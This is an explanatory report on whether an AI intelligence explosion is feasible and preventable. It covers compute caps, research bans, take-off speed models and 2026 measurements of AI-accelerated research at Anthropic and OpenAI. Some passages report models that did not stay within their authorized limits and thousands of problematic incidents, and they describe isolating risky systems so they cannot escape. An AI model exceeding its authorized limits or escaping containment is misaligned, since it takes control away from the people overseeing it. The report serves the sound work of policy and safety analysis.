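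A ban on research would slow the erosion. The table shows how much compute a run at the cap would be worth, compared with the same run when the cap began.

| Years since the cap began | 3 times a year, with nine-tenths of progress stopped | 3 times a year, with half of progress stopped | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 27 | 1,000 |
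| 5 | 1.7 | 16 | 243 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 243 | 59,000 | 10 billion |

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, although they say that banning research is usually a bad idea. If research continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that would go unmonitored, can do that in about a week, so anyone who had them could train the model without permission.

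The coalition could lower the cap as algorithms improve. To offset a 27-fold gain, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. But with lower limits, the coalition would have to search for ever smaller clusters, and eventually the rules would have to cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to do so.

Progress under a cap might be slower than the historical rate even without a research ban, because many past improvements helped mainly in large training runs. But a single discovery could also push progress above that rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A discovery like that could weaken the cap before inspectors knew about it, and a different approach to AI that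 needed far fewer chips might make the cap useless.

Enforcing the research ban would mean keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Inspectors could interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organizations. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not help spread nuclear weapons. But if AI systems can do the research themselves, knowing where the human researchers work would no longer be enough to enforce the ban.

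### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues do not call for an immediate halt in their paper, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published on 28 September 2026. GovAI's summary lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark as authors. The paper has 22 authors in all, including several employees of the companies whose work the proposals would slow.

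The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It discusses the obstacles from earlier sections and finds the evidence preliminary and mixed, but consistent with an explosion driven by software. If returns to research stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill estimated from historical data, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

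This figure depends heavily on the second condition, because Ho and Whitfill's own correction for compute brings their estimates below the threshold for acceleration. Still, at that speed AI would advance as much during six months of treaty negotiations as in five years at today's pace, which explains why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in advance.

They recommend that governments consider several ways to slow or constrain automated AI research:

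- requiring adequate safeguards before a company continues to develop or deploy its systems
- limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period
- arranging with data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs
- running risky systems on isolated networks, so that they cannot escape or send out sensitive results
- developing ways to verify an international agreement before anyone needs one

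These measures work only if governments know what is happening. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules do not adequately cover this use. They suggest that companies report how much research AI systems do, how fast algorithms improve, and how spending is divided between staff and compute. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside companies, and compare this with how American regulators supervise nuclear plants and banks. Forethought had earlier recommended watching for signs of a software explosion and putting safeguards in place before companies automate AI research.

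These proposals are much less demanding than the MIRI draft, and a government could adopt them without believing that an explosion is likely. But a limit on how fast capabilities may rise requires an agreed measure of capability and someone willing to enforce the limit when a company has the most to gain by continuing. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours.

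### Whether competition defeats prohibition

Vinge wrote in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such great economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Scher and colleagues' estimates support him where one country acts alone. The researchers think a pause by the United States might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and superintelligence might take longer.

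But Vinge's argument is weaker if everyone really is in deadly fear. A government that expects superintelligence to kill its own people gains nothing by building it before a rival does. Salib suggests that the situation may be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. For example, the outcomes might have these values for one of two countries:

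| | The other country holds back | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It builds** | 7 | 2 |

A side that is sure the other will hold back should hold back too, since 10 is more than 7, and a side that is sure the other will build should also build. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever the other side is more than 40% likely to do so. Verification can therefore change the outcome without changing what either side wants, by giving each a reason to trust that the other will hold back.

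If building alone were worth 12 instead of 7, each country would do better to build no matter what the other did. Vinge would then be right, unless a treaty could punish violations severely enough to change the payoffs. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous governments believe superintelligence is. Vinge can also reply that countries would not make a single decision to build it, but would reach it through small advances, each of which may look profitable and safe.

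The chip supply chain is another reason to doubt that someone else will always get there first. A country that wants to continue alone needs chips that very few factories can make. The computers Vinge had in mind did not have this constraint, and it may not last, since China is developing its own supply chain and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

The history of nuclear weapons gives each side some support. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 members, and Scher and colleagues credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the weapons anyway. Four failures in half a century may be a good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think even one would be too many for superintelligence.

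### What companies and governments did in 2026

Several AI companies stopped work in 2026 that they could have continued, after a series of failures to control their own systems. Olson (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

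In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

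These decisions count against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible. However, the companies were responding to security failures, not trying to prevent an intelligence explosion, and they chose for themselves when to stop and resume. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model in its own research, the use that matters most to the feedback loop.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pausing. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now stop only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the mechanism Vinge described. However, Anthropic's pauses later that year show that dropping the pledge did not rule out stopping.

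In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace is harder, because a company that slows down alone falls behind the others.

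Governments also took two steps, neither of which restricts chips, training runs or automated research. Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors but cannot be enforced in court. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks about advanced AI. The talks could eventually lead to something like the draft by Scher and colleagues, who want governments to introduce it in stages, beginning with measures to build trust.

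### Delay and lasting prevention

All the pauses of 2026 were delays. Stopping all training for a week may help a company repair its safeguards, but it has almost no effect on whether an intelligence explosion eventually happens. Lasting prevention would require restrictions that hold despite changes of government, new inventions and the ambitions of every country that could build the technology.

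Even a very reliable agreement would struggle to last that long. With a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about an 82% chance of surviving a decade, 36% of surviving fifty years and 13% of surviving a century, whereas the ban on thinking machines in *Dune* lasts ten thousand years.

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would prevent superintelligence temporarily, perhaps for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and governments could deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrations of power. People might then choose to allow an intelligence explosion. Solving alignment could end people's objections, and it would also remove the AI systems' reason for refusing in Salib's argument.

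A delay can also make a later explosion start with more effective compute. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling about every seven months, the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues quote, it would grow about 35-fold during a three-year ban on large training runs. If efficiency also tripled every year, developers would resume training with about 950 times the effective compute they had when the ban began. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the coalition limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, so that a country leaving the agreement could not draw on a large stockpile.

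## What take-off speed arguments assume about feasibility

The speed of take-off determines how much time governments would have to prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers have argued about this speed since at least 2008. Their arguments usually aren't evidence about whether an explosion can happen at all, though readers often treat them that way. An estimate that AI systems would take ten years to get from human level to far beyond it, if they ever reached human level, leaves open whether they ever will. A prediction that they will be far beyond human level by 2036 does imply that they can get there. Critics can also dispute the timing alone. In September 2026 the technologist Ramez Naam argued that an explosion is not imminent, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* His argument is compatible with an explosion in 2050.

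The speed of an explosion affects what it requires. A take-off that lasts a few weeks has to run on the chips that exist when it starts, so better software alone must be enough to drive it. If it lasts ten years, companies can build new factories and data centres, but governments also have ten years to stop them. A shortage of chips could therefore rule out a take-off of weeks and still permit one of ten years.

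### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated online whether generally intelligent AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* contains their posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

Yudkowsky thought that building a mind depends on a fairly small number of deep insights, so one project might find the last of them first. Its AI would then redesign itself, and each version would be better at the next redesign. Within weeks or even hours, the AI could be far ahead of the rest of the world combined, because rivals could not match its speed or easily transfer its improvements to their own systems, which would be built differently.

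Hanson replied that a capable mind consists of many small tools and pieces of knowledge. He argued that every project buys or copies most of what it uses, and that others buy or copy from it. He therefore expected AI to improve along with the whole economy, with no project gaining more than a modest lead.

They agreed that machines can surpass people. They disagreed about feasibility only on whether a single project could sustain runaway improvement from its own resources. How long the process would take and whether rivals could copy the improvements are questions about speed and concentration, not feasibility. A blogger at Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson considered it plausible at all.

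Hanson's alternative was still fast by ordinary standards. He had argued from economic history that output doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years in the industrial age. Another speed-up of similar size, which he thought machine intelligence might cause, would bring the doubling time down to weeks or months. An economy that doubled every two months would grow 64-fold in a year.

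Yudkowsky also argued that a loop feeding on itself would almost certainly either fizzle out or explode, because anything in between would require a finely balanced law of diminishing returns. If so, evidence against a very fast take-off would count against any take-off. The Jones model only partly supports this argument. It has an exact boundary between slowing down and speeding up, where the returns to research, r, equal 1, but growth just above that boundary can take a long time to become dramatic. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.98 times as long as the one before, the model reaches infinity only after 25 years.

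### Christiano's slow take-off

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, became the best-known defender of gradual take-off. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across a much larger part of the economy. He thought continuous acceleration was more likely because, before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world.

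Christiano defined take-off as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, so even slow take-off would be an economic upheaval. He stressed that slow take-off means AI changes the world more, and sooner, because weaker systems have large effects before the strongest ones arrive.

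Suppose that successive doublings of world output take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. The four-year doubling ends in year 28 and the one-year doubling starts in year 30, so this is a slow take-off. By year 31, output is 32 times its original level. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, the remaining ones take 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … years, which adds up to one year. Output in the model therefore becomes infinite after 32 years. The curve is:

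Y(t) = 32/(32 − t)

where Y is output compared with its starting level and t is time in years. No real economy could follow it to the end, but it meets even the strict definition of an explosion as singular growth. Slow take-off is therefore no evidence that an explosion is infeasible.

The example generalizes. Take-off is slow on any smooth curve where each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, as long as that fraction is more than a quarter and growth starts slowly enough to include a four-year doubling. Conversely, a fast take-off doesn't have to lead to an explosion, because a single invention might double world output in one year, after which growth returns to 3%.

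An intelligence explosion also might not show up in world output, if the gains stayed inside AI research or companies were slow to adopt them. Then neither kind of doubling would happen, at least for a while.

Christiano never treated gradual take-off as certain, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance. By November 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he saw "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies would produce AI much better than people at almost everything, and he was worried about a rapid intelligence explosion. If such systems arrived that soon and then doubled world output within a year, take-off would be fast by Christiano's definition, because world output has not yet doubled in any four-year period.

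### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's ratio, from the section on diminishing returns, divides optimization power, O, by recalcitrance, R, to give the speed at which a system's intelligence, I, grows:

dI/dt = O/R

Bostrom emphasized the "crossover", the point beyond which most of the optimization power comes from the system itself. After that, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence, and the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes, meaning how hard it is to improve the system further.

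The table assumes that the system supplies all the optimization power, in proportion to its intelligence, I. In every row, I starts at 1 and initially grows at one unit a year.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | After five weeks | After six months | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 1.11 | 2.0 | Infinite after one year |
| Stays the same | 1.10 | 1.6 | 22,000 |
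| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 1.10 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | 1.09 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

After five weeks, an observer whose measurements had a 2% error could not distinguish a runaway from a process already losing momentum. The current speed of progress is therefore much weaker evidence about feasibility than a change in speed over a long period.

The possibility of an explosion depends on Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance stays low or falls around the crossover, and does not follow from his ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance alone. An explosion would be unavailable if recalcitrance rose at least as fast as optimization power, because the extra effort would not make progress any faster.

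### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Tom Davidson tracked AI progress by the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate, which is easier to measure than intelligence. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His model first estimates how much additional effective compute the more capable AI needs. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms, so doubling both the number of chips and the algorithmic efficiency quadruples it. The model then estimates how quickly the world would close the gap.

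For example, suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Closing the gap then takes four years. If AI increasingly speeds up the work, so that each factor of ten takes half as long as the last, closing the gap takes 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months, or just under two years.

Davidson's probabilities for the length of take-off depend on where he starts the clock, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*:

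| Time from 20% to 100% automation | Cognitive tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | Not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The left-hand estimates are faster because Davidson expects companies to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expects significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation.

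All these probabilities are conditional on human-level AI arriving by 2100. Someone who gives that a 10% chance can accept Davidson's whole table and still put the chance of a take-off in under three years this century at only 5%.

The model also assumes that a finite amount of effective compute is enough for every task. If today's kinds of systems could never do the last few tasks, however large they became, full automation would be unavailable until someone invented a different kind. Full automation would not by itself show that the feedback loop is strong. In the four-year example, growing spending on chips could close most of the gap while AI contributed little to research. Progress might then slow as soon as the spending stopped growing.

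### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company uses AI to speed up its research. The company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

For this to happen, AI must take over every part of research that holds the rest back, including judgement about which ideas to pursue. The forecasters' later model, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), assumes part of this by having the automation of coding follow an S-shaped curve with an upper limit above 100%. With a limit of exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. They may well be right, but because the model assumes that coding can be fully automated, it isn't evidence that it can. If the real curve levelled off at 95%,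 the scenario's take-off would be unavailable.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were also unsure how to recognize the starting point. The original model relied on METR's time horizon, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they acknowledged that nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Outside forecasters from FutureSearch studied the models before publication and expected superhuman coders to take longer. They cited research bottlenecks, the commercial incentives of AI companies and government intervention. These are reasons for delay in a forecast of dates, but each could also stop an explosion altogether. Research could lack a necessary input, companies could choose not to continue, or governments could prevent the explosion.

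### What the grading can test

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's February review of its own forecasts, found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

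The overall grade depends a good deal on how the forecasters combined the measures. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned compute, and counting each prediction equally would have raised the average to 75%. METR's time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the predicted pace when they compared it with a trajectory from their model, but at 0.66 times when they compared it with the trajectory they had originally published, which contained an error.

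A more serious criticism, from the blog Second Thoughts, is that the grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research, the part of the scenario closest to the feedback loop, was at only 17% of its forecast. The forecasters said this was mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025.

By November the comparison had reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

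This latest comparison covers one measure at one company, whereas the February grade covered many. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

After METR's report, all the forecasters expected an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the new forecasts, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A simple model of Davidson's, one of the methods behind the forecast, gives about a year to superintelligence. It assumes that software alone can produce a singularity, so anyone who denies this has no reason to accept that estimate.

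Grading the scenario's predictions can show whether the world is ahead of the scenario or behind. It could also discredit the scenario's account of how AI research changes. For instance, if AI had stopped speeding up research by the end of 2027, changing the forecast's dates would not correct it. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and nine as not yet testable.

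But the February method can never rule out an explosion, because it estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then stretches the rest of the scenario to match. At 65% of the predicted pace, take-off moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 10%, the same arithmetic would give 2042 to 2052. Grades for 2025 and 2026 also cannot test what happens once people no longer contribute to the research, because no company has reached that stage. The forecasters doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether take-off would begin in 2027.

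The positions therefore need different tests, and some evidence would refute a claim about speed without affecting feasibility:

| Position | Claim about speed | Implied claim about feasibility | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Weeks or even hours, within one project | One project can sustain a runaway with what it has | AI does all of a project's research, yet progress slows or rivals keep up |
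| Hanson, 2008 | Gradual at first, then very fast growth across the economy | Superintelligence is possible, but a lone runaway is very unlikely | One project outgrows the rest of the world |
| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Powerful AI is possible, and weaker AI transforms the economy first | Output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling |
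| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast if effort grows and recalcitrance stays low | An explosion is possible if recalcitrance does not cancel the added effort | Recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power after the crossover |
| Davidson, 2023 | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, as a median | A finite amount of effective compute is enough, given that human-level AI arrives | AI stalls short of full automation despite enormous growth in effective compute |
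| AI 2027 | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | AI can take over all essential research, and compute does not halt the loop | Years pass after full automation of coding without superintelligence |

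## Measurements of the feedback loop in current AI systems

A weak form of the feedback loop already exists, with people still involved in it. Several groups tried to measure its strength in 2026, relying heavily on what AI companies chose to publish and what their staff said about their own work.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues reduced their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to one unknown. In the version they calibrated, the strength of the feedback loop is the product of three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if that product is above 1.

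- **Returns to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year, so a doubling of effort went with a doubling of efficiency. This gives a value of about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. The calibration assumes that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same. In its units, this is an elasticity of 6.5.
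- **The effect of capability on research effort.** Hardly any data exist on this, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large it would have to be.

The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. With returns of 1, a laboratory that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep up its pace, because the remaining discoveries are harder. But the doubling also adds 4.5 ECI points. At 15% each, these roughly double research effort, so the loop just about sustains itself.

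Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's effect so far from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time were not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a more recent survey Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is 1.09. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have needed to rise more than ninefold.

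### Why the fourfold gain is probably too high

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but use it because even this figure leaves the loop below the threshold. The figure is self-reported, and outsiders have had little success checking such reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar staff survey in an Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was a problem, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

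People may also report the wrong quantity. In another survey, of technical workers in general, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. A researcher who can make charts three times as fast may make extra charts that add little value. METR had some doubts about even these value estimates, partly because its own staff gave lower ones.

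A controlled trial would be better evidence, but METR (2026) reported in February that its new trial of AI tools had become unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI. Those who took part had probably gained less from AI than those who refused, so the trial was likely to understate the speed-up. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

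Counting output avoids the problem of self-reports but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that it would still imply researchers were more than twice as productive, provided that each line of code was worth as much as before. For example, if coding has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output and nothing else changes, eight times the code doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. Other METR researchers disagree with him. Equal value per line is a demanding condition, since AI makes it easy to write more code than a task requires.

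Labour makes up about a third of research spending. If its weight in research effort roughly matches that share, even a true fourfold gain in staff productivity would raise research effort only about 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)), or 3% per ECI point.

### How easily the verdict changes

The inputs to the threshold are just as uncertain. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the fifth row, which changes two.

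| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain achieved per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| AI labour is a tenth of the research budget and grew a hundredfold in a year | 20% | 9% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, with a weight of one-third | 15% | 3% |
| The gain is only twofold, and applies only to labour | 15% | 1.5% |
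| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 19% |

Tenfold growth is the highest of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and at that rate the loop would already be strong enough. The hundredfold growth is loosely based on a figure from OpenAI, which reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has grown that much faster than the calibration assumes, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is higher. All the rows also treat better algorithms as equivalent to more compute, which may be wrong if the best algorithms work only in large training runs.

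The last row shows why Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and early models gave researchers almost no help. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI's hundredfold shift of compute also suggests the company now finds AI labour far more useful. If most of the gain is recent, the current figure is above the average and could already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period, but they do not rule out that it soon will be.

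### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, the technologist who argued in September that an explosion is not imminent, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The figures of 15% and 9% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong.

Most of this difference could come from how generously each side treats the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues showed that even the highest available estimate of AI's benefit fell short. If staff gains count for only a third of research effort, their threshold implies a shortfall of about fivefold when the true gain is fourfold, and about tenfold when it is twofold. Naam's range is therefore compatible with the same theory of the loop, but only if AI's help to researchers has been modest or compute limits how much their work can speed up research overall.

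Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of how often its models finished internal research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Based on ECI scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, to reach about four hours, 16 times as long.

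He acknowledges that this compares different kinds of task. The flat trend is also hard to interpret, because researchers may give better models harder work of the same length. The measure concerns autonomy, whereas the strength of the loop depends on productivity. A researcher who corrects an agent twice during a four-hour task may still save most of that time. OpenAI's data are good evidence that AI cannot yet run research alone, but weaker evidence of how much it speeds up the people who run it.

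### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, always under human supervision. However, Anthropic's own models rated the work, and a larger share does not show that the research got done sooner. Naam points out that in the same data, AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

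In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

OpenAI also scores its models on an "RSI Index" of skills useful for recursive self-improvement, such as finding faults in research systems and improving training recipes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving systems, warns that 57.9% is neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close OpenAI is to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula, so outsiders cannot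 repeat the test.

Anthropic has also promised specific security measures for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risks but found it plausible that they had already crossed the two-years-in-one threshold.

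Anthropic has changed its position since the August finding of no twofold acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that, in a filing for its stock market flotation, the company says it has passed its own threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold speed-up mentioned in the last section. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It used Anthropic's version of the ECI, including scores for three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5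 to 2.8).

METR credited AI with most of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began about when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which fits METR's explanation. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

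Anthropic's redactions keep the public from checking much of this reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

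Salvaggio (2026) is more suspicious in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before going public and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic also has conflicting incentives, since a story about accelerating progress may attract investors, but a twofold or greater speed-up triggers expensive security commitments.

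The scores can be interpreted in more than one way. Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for this. Todd had already made a similar point in May in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he inferred from Mythos's price that it was about five times as large as earlier models. If its training compute also rose fivefold, the extra compute would account for about ten ECI points, based on the slope in the calibration.

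In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a steady trend with one jump at Mythos. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line. This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing changed except one large model, but it does not settle how much of the doubling remains after correcting for model size. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli, whose model separates efficiency from capability, tested METR's result on public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

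METR's range for the speed-up is wide, at 1.3 to 3 times. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani list two of METR's reasons for caution. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, or Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how fast it was already improving.

### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

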